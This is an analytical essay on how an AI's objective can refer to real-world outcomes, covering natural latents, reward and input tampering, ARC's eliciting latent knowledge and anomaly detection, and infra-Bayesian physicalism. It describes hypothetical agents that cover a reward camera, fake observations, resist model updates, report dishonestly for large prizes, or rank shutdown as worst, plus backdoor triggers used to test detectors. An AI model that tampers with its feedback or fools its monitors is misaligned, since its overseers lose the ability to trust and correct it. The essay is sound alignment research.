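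The 2023 post used a weaker form of redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell call "stochastic". It requires only that once we know one observable, the other adds no information about the latent, even if neither determines it. The drawback is that two agents' natural latents can differ by irrelevant noise. One might be the bias of a coin, and the other that bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date. In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists approximately, one of the stricter kind does too. Their post about the 2025 paper, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, now has a note that this proof had a fatal flaw. The title of a "Redux" post from August 2026 repeats the claim. The theorems above use the stricter definition and don't depend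 on this claim.

### The result of an honestly recorded game

In the game at the wooden board, let *X*₁ be the record of the moves and any resignation, and let *X*₂ be everything visible on the hall screen, including its brightness and any flicker. Suppose the equipment works and nobody interferes with it. The result satisfies redundancy because an observer can find it by replaying the moves in the record or by reading the word on the screen, and will always get the same answer. It also satisfies mediation because, once the observer knows that White won, the moves don't help predict the screen. The screen shows "win" after every game that White wins, and its brightness has nothing to do with chess. The result is therefore a natural latent over the record and the screen.

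Wentworth and Lorell describe a very similar case in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). Alice draws random purple and green lines, makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it, and sends the copy to Bob, who adds new purple lines. To predict Bob's picture from Alice's, one needs to remember only the green lines. These correspond to the result of the game, Alice's purple lines to the details of the moves, and Bob's purple lines to the flicker of the screen.

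An AI system might model the logging computer as a set of voltages and have no variable for the result. If the system predicts the record and the screen as well as an ordinary observer does, and its latent variables account for the connection between them, then the result must be a function of those latent variables. This answers the claim that "win" would have nothing to refer to in such a system's model.

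The argument requires the system to share our predictions but not our concepts. This doesn't make the function easy to find. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words go with which natural latents, and the reviewer of the 2023 post adds that a system with plenty of computing power might store the information in a form that is hard to read.

Occasional faults don't matter much. Suppose White wins half of all games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. An observer who knows nothing about a game then has 1.5 bits of uncertainty about its result. If the screen shows a wrong word at random in one game out of a thousand, someone who has read the screen has at most about 0.012 bits of uncertainty left. By the theorem, any latent that satisfies mediation then determines the result to within about 0.025 bits.

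The natural latent depends on which observables we choose. If the screen also shows the number of moves, the result alone no longer satisfies mediation, and the natural latent becomes the result together with the number of moves. This doesn't harm an objective about winning, because the result still satisfies redundancy, which alone makes it a function of any mediating latent. The final score of a football match is a harder case, because nobody can work it out from either half alone, so it isn't a natural latent over the two halves. It is one over an accurate match report and an accurate scoreboard.

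A more serious limitation is that mediation and redundancy treat *X*₁ and *X*₂ alike. While the recording is accurate, "the result of the game" and "the word on the screen" always have the same value, so they are a single natural latent under two names. The same is true of registers A and B when *point* and *reset* are the only actions. The natural latent is their shared value, and the theorems don't determine which register is the real score. States in which the registers differ have zero probability, and forging the display would break the redundancy that the guarantee depends on.

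### One position on wood and in a file

A natural latent over this game's record and screen concerns only this game, but we also want to say that a position on a wooden board and a position in a file can be the same. A similar question led Wentworth and Lorell to the theorem in their August 2024 post on robust natural latents over mixed distributions. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of a marker, and also over the parts of a car, but what makes these the same redness? They state the theorem and leave its connection to this question for later.

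Let P₁, …, Pₖ be different probability distributions over the same observables, such as one for markers and one for cars, mixed with weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. A single rule defines a latent by giving its value, or the probability of each value, for any observation. The theorem is that if the latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each of the original distributions.

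If "stays so" means that the error is small for every choice of weights, the proof is trivial, since we can set one weight to 1 and the rest to 0. The post also proves a version in which the error only has to stay level as the weights change slightly. The redundancy error of the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate errors, so the error for distribution *j* is at most the mixture's error divided by its weight, αⱼ. A similar argument covers mediation. If the mixture's error is 0.01 bits and two media are equally common, the error for each is at most 0.02 bits. But if one medium makes up only a thousandth of the mixture, its bound is 10 bits, which is too loose to be useful. A newly invented encoding would start out rare, so this version guarantees little about it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a related counterexample.

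A commenter on the August 2024 post tries to connect the theorem with redness. Suppose a collection of images contains red cars and red apples in unknown proportions. If nearly all of them are cars, a latent that summarises the collection will mostly be about cars. But if the latent has to work for every proportion, it should exclude anything specific to cars or apples and keep only redness.

This picture is helpful, but it doesn't work for two patches of the same object, because they share more than their colour. If one patch belongs to a car, so does the other, and redness doesn't include that information. The natural latent over the mixture would be the colour together with the kind of object.

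Chess positions raise the same difficulty. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are observations of the same carrier a minute apart, then seeing wood the first time is a reason to expect wood the second time, so the position alone doesn't satisfy mediation.

The theorem does apply if the observables are two separate carriers. Let *X*₁ be the board in the hall, which is always wooden. Let *X*₂ be a copy in the next room, which the organisers keep on a second wooden board at some tournaments and in a text file at others, for reasons unrelated to the play. An observer who can read both boards and files can recover the position from either carrier. Once the observer knows the position, the hall board doesn't help predict whether the copy is a board or a file. So the position is a natural latent however common each kind of copy is, even if all the copies are of one kind. In this sense it is one abstraction in two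 media, because the same decoder satisfies both conditions for any mixture of them.

However, a latent that is natural in each medium separately may not be natural across both, because the media can conflict. Suppose two chess clubs save positions in the same file format, except that one uses capital letters for White's pieces and the other uses them for Black's. Within each club the position is a natural latent, but each club needs its own decoder. If the clubs' files are mixed, the same string of letters can stand for two different positions, and nobody could tell which from the file alone.

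### Lewis on what words can refer to

The idea that the world helps to fix what we refer to is older than this mathematics. David Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) replies to Putnam's argument that if words refer to whatever would make our theories true, then almost any consistent theory is true, because in a large enough world some assignment of things to words will always make it true. Lewis found this conclusion incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference. He proposed that some things are more eligible as referents than others, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. The coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object, but that object is a very poor candidate for the meaning of a word. The properties of fundamental physics are the most eligible, and cats and pencils are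 less eligible because long chains of definitions connect them to physics. The best interpretation of a language balances the eligibility of its referents against the truth of what its speakers believe. Lewis insisted that this constraint applies whether or not anyone states it, since otherwise it would be one more sentence for Putnam to reinterpret. He also accepted some indeterminacy, and thought that undetached rabbit parts were at most a little less eligible than rabbits.

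Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position "anti-nominalism" because it divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. Philosophers disagree about whether it was Lewis's considered view, and Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Lewis on magnetism* that it was not. Either way, Lewis's test looks less favourable to chess than Wentworth and Lorell's, because a physical definition of a win that covered boards, files and helicopters would be extremely long. A natural latent needs only the right pattern of shared information, not a short physical definition. But people and machines can change that pattern, since it depends on how often things happen together, while they can't change Lewis's natural boundaries.

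### Too few examples

In June 2026 someone learning the theory complained, in *A Test Suite for Concepts*, that people writing about it keep using the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although debates about alignment are often about concepts like these. The post also objects to hand-waving between the mathematics and the examples. It proposes a standard set of cases for testing each new piece of theory, including balls in general and one particular ball called Bluey, and dogs in general and one particular dog. The more difficult cases include monogamy and consciousness.

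The complaint seems fair. The coin calculation is exact, but the paper's treatment of gases is explicitly informal, and the chess example above is easy because someone built the screen to copy one fact from the record. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised a related worry about circularity. The commenter preferred to start from an observation, as thermodynamics did with heat, rather than assume that dogs are things and work backwards. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and say that their main focus has moved to finding the next one.

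A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggests adding chairs, but worries that stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats differ so much physically that all they have in common is that one person can sit on them. Dogs or a gas are unified in a different way. Another commenter mentions studies in which people sort objects mainly by shape, while dogs rely more on size and texture, and wonders whether useful concepts depend on the goals of whoever has them.

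Scores may be more like chairs than like temperature. The record of a chess game determines many things besides the result, such as the number of captures and the square the last piece moved to. An engineer could display any of these on a screen, and it would then be a natural latent over the record and that screen. The result counts as the score because players and organisers use it to settle who won. Basketball and golf scores are both scores because of how people use them, even though a high score wins at basketball and a low score wins at golf, and knowing one tells us nothing about the other.

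This doesn't make scores arbitrary. Once a screen is reliably connected to a game, the connection is a fact about the world that any good observer could discover, whether or not they care about chess. People's use of scores also leaves evidence, such as who receives the prize, and a natural latent might exist over observables that include this evidence. But a system that modelled the equipment accurately and the people badly could find every natural latent in the equipment and still be unable to identify which one was the score.

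The follow-up post *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* adds that latent variables belong to an environment, and that if the environment changes, an agent will need a new model with new latents. A system that adds its own files and screens to the world changes the environment in which the result of the game was a natural latent. The earlier correlations can't settle whether a new screen shows that result. Someone trying to find out would probably ask how the screen came to show what it does.

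## The view that an encoding counts only if it came about in the right way

The hall screen may show "win" because White won, or because someone typed "win" into the file. On the causal view, a physical state carries a value of a task variable only if it came about in the right way, so the same pixels can encode a win on one occasion and nothing on another. People already think about records this way. A photograph of a finish line is evidence of who won the race because light from the runners produced it, while a painting made from imagination is not, even if it matches the result. It is hard to specify which causal histories count without ruling out every new kind of record.

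### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards will probably take the wrong link in the causal chain as its goal. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument in plain terms, using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a reinforcement learning agent, which learns what actions bring it the most reward, receives the number that the camera records. The designers hope that the agent will make the world better.

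As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, every past reward matches both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. The agent can test which number determines its reward by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 on it. The camera sees 1, so the agent gets a reward of 1 and learns that rewards don't always match the box. From then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

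This experiment could not have favoured the box, because the reward comes through the camera. The same is true of any message about a goal. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues point out that "no observation can refute that".

The argument assumes that the agent considers both hypotheses plausible, which it will do unless it has strong innate convictions about what look like minor details. It also assumes that the agent can interfere with its own feedback and that it plans rationally, which includes testing a hypothesis when the test sacrifices little reward. The test can be worthwhile even for an agent that is nearly sure the box is what matters. Suppose it is 99% sure, and can keep the box at 0.7 by doing useful work. If the camera is what matters, a piece of paper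 would raise its reward from 0.7 to 1 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3 units of reward, while spending one step on the experiment sacrifices at most 0.7.

The Conversation also concludes that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera. This further assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that it would beat humans in a direct contest. The point about reference doesn't depend on either assumption.

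A designer might try to build into the agent the belief that rewards are about the box, but would then have to specify the box in terms of the agent's own model, which is the pointers problem again. Cohen and colleagues discuss other approaches and have concerns about all of them. An agent could be myopic, caring only about the near future, or averse to risk. It could imitate people, or choose at random among the better actions that a person might plausibly take (quantilization). It could also infer what people want from how they behave (inverse reinforcement learning).

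The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the objection that a trained system may not be optimising reward. In much of reinforcement learning, the training program uses rewards to adjust a network's parameters, and the network need not represent reward at all. If the network never covered a camera during training, that behaviour was never reinforced. The interview also discusses how far an analogy with evolution supports the objection. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't aim to have as many as possible.

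This is a good objection to treating the argument as a prediction about every system trained with rewards. It is weaker against the agent in the argument, which explicitly models where its rewards come from and plans to get more of them. It also doesn't help a designer who wants the system to aim at the game's result, because a system that isn't pursuing reward may still be pursuing the word on the screen.

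### Tampering with a reward function and with its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can break the link between its reward and its task. Rewards usually come from a reward function, a program that converts information about the world into a number. An agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites this program or interferes with the feedback that trains it. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone and gives it false information. For example, a self-driving car could find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. An agent could also hold a piece of paper in front of a camera that feeds the reward function.

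Their example of input tampering is a small grid in which an agent has to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One square on the grid lets it add a fake diamond to its view, which stays in place as the agent moves, like a picture taped to the camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fake diamonds disappear. The agent therefore gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

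We can write the observation at time *t* as *O*ₜ = *O*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ), where *S*ₜ includes the features that matter to the task, such as where the diamonds are, and Θₜ describes how those features appear in the observation. Everitt and colleagues count a change in Θₜ as tampering only if it falls outside an intended range. When an agent turns its head, it changes how moving a diamond would affect what it sees, but designers expect that. If a picture covers part of the lens, moving a real diamond doesn't change that part of the view.

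An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function has little reason to rewrite that function, even to make it always return the maximum, because the change earns no credit under the current function. But this doesn't stop the agent from taping pictures to the lens, since the current function scores what the pictures show as if it were real.

Hibbard's 2012 remedy for the problem with inputs is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps a belief state, a summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to predict what it will see next. If the reward function depends on the belief state instead of the camera image, the agent gains nothing from fake diamonds, because it knows that it put them there. It still uses its observations, but only as evidence about the world. In the box example, the agent would know that it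 had written the 1 on the paper, so covering the box would not change its estimate of how good the world is.

This works only if the belief state represents the diamonds. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the real diamonds in this grid, because the pictures can come off and the agent will then see what is behind them. If the pictures could never come off, tracking hidden diamonds might not improve any prediction, and the model could stop doing it. Everitt and colleagues accept that the method can't capture progress on a task that no possible observation would reveal.

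The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in an agent with the other. This could give an agent a reason to prevent updates to its model. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will always use its present model, provided that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But the agent might still get itself into belief states that the reward function misinterprets.

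Rewarding beliefs therefore moves the pointers problem inside the agent, where the designer needs a decoder for belief states instead of camera images. A designer might still prefer this problem, because an agent that isn't trying to change its model keeps a stable relation between its beliefs and the world. That stability makes the beliefs interpretable in principle, but the designer still has to work out how to interpret them.

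### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls a version of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". Its usual example is a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any action the owner might take, and the owner wants to choose actions that keep the diamond safe. But a thief could tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake. The system may model the theft in detail while predicting footage that looks normal.

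The owner could train another component, a reporter, to determine from the system's internal state whether the diamond is there. People would supply the right answers in cases they can check. A reporter that translates what the system represents about the diamond would fit this training as well as one that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers would differ only when the footage would fool people, and people can't label those cases. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the box and the camera, with human judgement in place of the camera.

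ARC proposes asking why the diamond appears on the footage. Suppose the owner has a set of examples in which the diamond appeared only when it was there. The normal explanation is roughly that the cameras kept picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The arrangement of atoms changes, and the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation no longer applies. If it did, it is hard to see in what sense the thief would have stolen anything.

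The general method, mechanistic anomaly detection, is to look for an explanation of a model's behaviour on the training data, such as predicting that a diamond will appear, in terms of the model's own computation, and then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs, this method flags cases where the model reaches its usual output through different computation, even if the input looks familiar. An unusual input is allowed if the model handles it in the usual way.

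### How to detect a glider

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the idea in a simpler world. The game of life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one square right and one square down.

Some scientists watch this world through two sensors, A and B, which detect whether the cells beneath them are alive. The sensors lie on a diagonal 25 cells apart, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from one to the other. The scientists know nothing about the rules or about gliders, but they notice that B often fires 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if the two were independent, this "A-B pattern" would occur once in a million steps. It actually occurs about a hundred times. They guess that some object travels from A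 to B, and call it a glider.

The scientists then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the model contains a large grid that starts with 10% of its cells alive, runs for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the two sensors would report. The scientists want to find whatever in the model corresponds to gliders, without anyone having to look at the grid and recognise them.

ARC does this by looking for an argument that A-B patterns should be common. The argument can fall short of proof, and it can treat events as independent until there is a reason not to. The crudest argument assumes that every cell is independent at every step. Under that assumption, the estimated share of live cells is 10% at the start, 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two. The assumption also makes the sensors independent of each other, so the argument can't explain the pattern.

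A better argument adds a particular series of events. A glider's five cells appear by chance at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% for each location, and the cells in its path are probably empty. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, less than half the true rate but forty times the rate expected by coincidence. ARC points out that the estimate ignores gliders that form later and understates how much debris gets in the way.

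The scientists can now use the argument to tell whether a glider caused a new A-B pattern. They check whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear. If both are true, a glider caused the pattern. If not, the pattern was a coincidence or had another cause.

A realistic explanation would include several causes, and the scientists don't want a detector that accepts them all. ARC imagines that an acorn, another small pattern, sometimes grows between the sensors and sets off both. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between A and B, and acorns explain the other 0.01%. The scientists require an explanation to account for at least 99.9%, and they search for one that meets this standard without covering the new case. If the new case involves an acorn, an explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99%, so they flag the case as possibly not a glider.

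This search can easily reject too much. Every case has some rare feature, such as one particular distant cell being alive. The scientists could split their argument into one part for when that cell is alive and one for when it is dead, then keep only the second. That part would explain nearly everything in training but fail to cover the new case, so the detector would reject every glider. ARC hopes to prevent this through the structure of arguments. An argument about gliders that never uses the distant cell should still cover cases in which that cell is alive.

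### Glider guns and strawberries

A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. If one forms near A, the gliders it fires are real, but in training, gliders were explained as appearing by chance at the start, so the detector would flag these as anomalies. ARC accepts that rejecting unusual gliders could be a serious problem, because the scientists wanted a glider detector, and an anomaly detector, though useful, is not one.

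Its suggested fix is to identify a glider as the latest common cause of the two sensors firing. The gun also causes both firings, but the glider is a later cause, so how the glider formed should no longer matter. To apply this, the scientists would look for explanations that cover the correlation in training and also cover each sensor firing in the new case. If any such explanation fails to cover the connection between the two firings, the case may not involve a glider. ARC is unsure whether this will work, partly because it isn't clear what a correlation means in a single case.

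The same method is meant to identify a real strawberry on a plate. The scientists' correlation becomes the one between the shape, colour, seeds and flavour that people observe in strawberries, and an object counts if these go together for the usual reason. ARC gives its expected verdicts on a range of cases, including these:

| Case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider passes through A and a different one through B | Not a glider |
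| A glider hits debris after A, and a new one forms and travels to B | Not a glider |
| A glider gun produces the glider | Hopefully a glider |
| Machinery clears debris from a glider's path | Hopefully a glider |
| A robot picks a strawberry in a field | A strawberry |
| A laboratory imitates a strawberry's look and flavour | Not a strawberry |
| A machine copies a strawberry atom by atom | Not a strawberry |
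| Someone synthesises a strawberry's genome and grows the plant | Not a strawberry |

The verdict on the atomic copy is surprising. The copy's properties produce the usual observations in the usual way, but they go together because a machine copied them, not because of the plant's evolutionary history. ARC at first thought the verdict was a bug but came to think it was right. ARC compares the case to that of a person who asks an AI system to move them somewhere and would not accept being killed and replaced by a perfect copy.

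In chess, the causal view is much more plausible for the objective "win this game" than for "reach a won position". A position copied from a wooden board into a file is still the same type of position, but a record of this game's result needs some connection with this game.

### Whether two mechanisms can be told apart

Even if a reading has a clear normal cause, it may be hard to tell when a different cause has produced it. In number theory, for example, if *n* is prime, then *xⁿ* and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*, for every integer *x*. This gives a quick test for primes, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes it for every *x*. Primes and numbers like 561 pass for different reasons, and the test doesn't separate them. Mathematicians found a small change to the test that does, but nobody has shown that a comparable fix exists for every pair of mechanisms in a neural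 network.

Researchers can study this in real models by using backdoors. A researcher trains a model to do a task normally but to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The detector receives examples of normal inputs and has to recognise when a new input has set off the backdoor. Because the researcher put the backdoor there, they can easily check the detector's answers.

Work on measurement tampering is closer to the vault. Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced four text datasets in which each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, either the outcome occurred or the measurements were tampered with. A detector has to tell these cases apart, using a model that predicts the measurements well. The paper's methods did better than simple baselines on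 most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement. This early test used models far weaker than current ones, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as tampering, so it provides little evidence about new encodings whose status is in dispute.

Explaining a model's prediction is also different from explaining what happens in the world. Suppose the model has an internal rule that resembles "objects stay where they are" on all the training data but isn't quite the same. A thief might find a theft that, under this rule, counts as an ordinary case of a diamond staying put. The model would then predict normal footage in its usual way, and the detector would not flag the theft. A defender of the method can reply that if the model predicts the footage correctly, it must somehow account for what the thief did, and this should change the explanation. That seems right for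 many thefts, but it is difficult to assess in general without a precise definition of an explanation.

### When the new route is legitimate

Suppose the tournament organisers install another display that gets the result by radio instead of cable. Nearly everyone would accept that it shows the result of the game. But the earlier readings can be explained without mentioning radio, so a strict rule that every reading must have the same explanation as before would reject the new display. It would also reject the first chess game played by email, and Haugeland's game with helicopters. Such a rule protects against forgery only by excluding every new medium.

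Sometimes we can avoid the difficulty by dividing the causal chain in two. If there has never been a cure for cancer, a new drug can't cure patients for the normal reason. But the doctors only need the tests to show good health for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. The steps leading to recovery can be new, as long as the steps from recovery to the test results are familiar. Using the latest common cause also allows for glider guns, which change how a glider forms but not how it sets off the sensors.

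A new encoding changes the other half of the chain, the route from the game to the display, even if the game itself is ordinary. The scientists' method also cannot start from a correlation between the old display and the new one, because the training data contain no readings from the new one.

Looking for the latest common cause can also pick out the wrong thing. The hall screen and the web scoreboard both depend on the file, so their latest common cause is the file, not the game. An objective identified this way would not protect against the forged record. The designer would need to choose observations that have only the game in common, such as the hall screen and a spectator's handwritten notes. But to choose them, the designer would already have to know which part of the chain is the task variable, which is what the method was supposed to find.

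A looser rule would accept any reliable route from the game to the display, including cables, radio or a clerk with chalk. This rule needs a standard of reliability. The intended range of variation that Everitt and colleagues describe suggests a test based on what the display would have shown if the game had ended differently. The radio display would have shown "loss" if White had lost, while a card printed with "win" would not have changed.

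This standard works well for simple equipment. It is harder to apply to a display that an AI system controls, because what the display would have shown depends on what the system would have chosen to do. A system might report every result honestly except in games with a large prize. Whether its display is reliable then depends on which possible games we consider, and that stays open unless the designer decides it in advance.

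The looser rule also gives up much of the original idea. A reading no longer has to come about in the same way as earlier ones, as long as the new route would turn each possible result into the right reading. Two routes can meet this condition with no materials or history in common, because they only need to compute the same function from results to readings.

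## The view that an objective can be stated over computations

If all that matters about a display is the function it computes, a designer could state the objective in terms of computations instead of displays. The objective would depend on which computations run in the world and what they output, and a general rule would determine which physical states run them. Checkmate seems to suit this approach, because a short program can check whether any position is mate. The designer would not need to list in advance the physical forms a won position could take. But the approach would depend on the general rule, and philosophers have argued that under the most obvious rule, every rock runs every computation.

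### Beliefs about programs and beliefs about physics

Kosoy and Appel developed a detailed theory of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They start from the same problem as de Blanc, that an agent's values may use terms that its best theory of physics doesn't contain. Their solution is to treat value as a property of the computations that physical processes carry out. They reject the alternative of requiring every hypothesis to include a translation from its physical states into a fixed set of terms, because those terms could then be used in the hypothesis's laws of physics. Once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, for example, it takes little extra complexity to add that a constant of physics doubles when all the paperclips are red. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would take this absurd possibility too seriously.

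The theory begins with a fixed list of programs. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program on the list. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know which assignment is correct, just as someone can know the rules of chess and not know whether a position is won. A hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about the physical state and the computational universe. Different hypotheses can have different sets of states. Under one hypothesis, for example, a certain lamp might light if a certain program outputs "mate".

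The agent can hold this belief without giving "mate" a specific probability, because its beliefs are sets of probability distributions. It judges each course of action by the worst expected loss over the set, where loss is a number the agent tries to minimize. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes this approach, called infra-Bayesianism, as a way to analyse learning agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world can never assume this, because it can't contain a full description of something larger than itself.

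### A lamp that lights for mate

Suppose a program examines one complicated chess position and outputs 1 if it is checkmate and 0 if it isn't. The agent hasn't worked out the answer. A machine in the room has a lamp, and the agent believes the lamp lights 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 20% of the time if the output is 0. We want to know whether the machine runs the program.

Kosoy and Appel answer such questions with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. It attaches to each possibility a set α of all the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If α is {1}, the physical state settles that the output is 1, so something has run the program. If α is {0, 1}, the physical state doesn't reflect the output, and the program hasn't run.

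To test whether the transform can attach a set, we change the output to another member of α, leave the physical state alone, and check whether the agent's original beliefs allow the new combination. Suppose the output is really 1, and the lamp is on but the program hasn't run. If we change the output to 0, the lamp is on without a mate, which the agent believes happens only 20% of the time, so the chance of this case is at most 20%. The chance that the lamp is off and the program hasn't run is at most 10%, because the lamp is off only 10% of the time when the output is 1. The total chance that the program hasn't run is therefore at most 30%.

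In general, this limit is 1 − *d*(*P*₀, *P*₁). *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the agent's probability distributions over physical states for the two outputs, and *d* is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the faulty lamp, *d* is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Other lamps give these limits:

| Machine | Lamp lights if mate | Lamp lights if no mate | Greatest chance that the program hasn't run |
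|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable lamp | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reliable lamp, wired in reverse | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Faulty lamp | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Lamp that is always on | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The designer doesn't have to specify whether a lit lamp means mate. Reversing the wiring makes no difference, because all that matters is whether the physical state depends on the output. Notation doesn't matter either, because if the agent knows that two mate-checking programs always agree, a machine that runs one also settles the output of the other.

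The theory also lets an agent keep its objective unchanged through some changes of ontology. Suppose the agent learns that the lamp is made of atoms, and that the atoms depend on the program only through whether the lamp is lit. Kosoy and Appel prove that the same facts about computations then hold in the more detailed model. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, needed a new translation after every such discovery.

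Ordinary probabilities would make the transform useless. Suppose the agent gave mate a probability of exactly ½. If there were any chance that the output was 0 and the program hadn't run, we could change the output to 1 in those cases, which would raise the probability of mate above ½. The agent's beliefs don't allow that, so the program would count as having run even if the lamp was always on. Kosoy similarly says in a comment that the universe always counts as running 2 + 2, because we already know the output.

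This makes it doubtful that there is an objective fact about which programs run. If a position is mate under an agent's hypothesis, then under that hypothesis every physical state settles that it is mate. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned the fact, the universe does contain it. Another agent who knew this would have to agree. Kosoy and Appel say only that there is "possibly" a sense in which such facts are objective. Their reply seems reasonable for facts the agent has worked out on its own hardware, but it is less convincing for facts a designer put in its starting beliefs.

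### Stating a win as a computation

The agent also needs an objective over computations. One of Kosoy and Appel's examples is an agent whose objective is to maximize the number of gliders in the Game of Life, a grid world. Kosoy and Appel use a program that computes a cell's state from the earlier states of the cells around it. A stretch of the grid's history counts as real if physics settles the program's output at every step, including the earlier steps the stretch depends on.

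The same recipe could work for chess. The program would take a position and a move and return the next position. A game would be real if the world ran this program for every move, whether on wood, in a computer or with helicopters. If ℓ(*g*) is the loss for a complete game *g*, the agent's loss would be

*L* = min over real games *h* of ( max over ways *g* of completing *h* of ℓ(*g*) ).

Here *h* may be unfinished, and the maximum means the agent assumes the worst about how it would have ended. The minimum means only the best real game counts. If a win has a loss of 0, a single win anywhere brings the agent's loss to 0.

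This objective is about types of game, not tokens. It depends on whether physics settles certain outputs, so replaying the same won game on a second board adds nothing, but the second board would satisfy the objective equally well if the first didn't exist. An agent that worked through a won game in its own memory would also have run it. The theory allows the objective to mention the agent's own source code, but a simulation of the agent playing the game would run that code too. This makes "win this game" hard to express in terms of computations alone.

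The objective still needs definitions. Kosoy and Appel would define diamond within some theory of physics, then ask whether the world runs that theory's computations on histories containing diamond. The theory could be classical physics or quantum mechanics, and the two resulting definitions might agree in our universe but not in others. Kosoy and Appel regard neither definition as the right one. The rules of chess leave less room for such disagreement, though someone still has to choose which program represents them.

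### Why the theory can't penalise a loss

The bridge transform can show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal some small process that depends on the program. Since the agent plans for the worst case, this limitation restricts what it can value.

Suppose a designer sets the loss at 0 if the world runs a won game of chess, ½ if it runs no game, and 1 if it runs a lost game. Even if the agent sees no chess, it can't exclude a lost game running in some undetected detail, so it assumes a loss of 1. It therefore treats the absence of a game as being as bad as a lost game. Kosoy and Appel prove that, whatever loss function the designer chooses, the agent behaves as if it had one whose value never rises when physics determines more facts about computations. They call this restriction on the loss function the monotonicity principle.

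Under this rule, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. The agent can prefer red to green, but it must rank being in neither as the worst outcome and having copies in both as the best. Similarly, an objective for a game could count the different wins the world runs, but it couldn't subtract losses. This rules out many ordinary scores, such as those with penalty points.

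Outside games, an agent that cares only about its own experiences has to rank death as the worst outcome, which is a bad property in a system that people may want to shut down. Other agents have to rank the destruction of everything they care about as the worst outcome. People don't seem to have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds that would be worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel suggest that the principle may apply only to perfect physicalists, which people aren't, or that the formalism may be wrong. They also argue that the practical damage might be small, because an AI system would wrongly choose a terrible future over destruction only if those were the only options left, and by then something would already have gone badly wrong. They give a more worrying case, in which a system serving several users makes a separate world for each, and one user's world contains things that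 another considers atrocities. In a review about a year later, Kosoy called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the requirement. If they work, the objection to penalty points no longer applies, but the difficulty with simulated games remains because it comes from valuing computations at all. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which extends the theory to quantum physics, still calls the framework "somewhat tentative".

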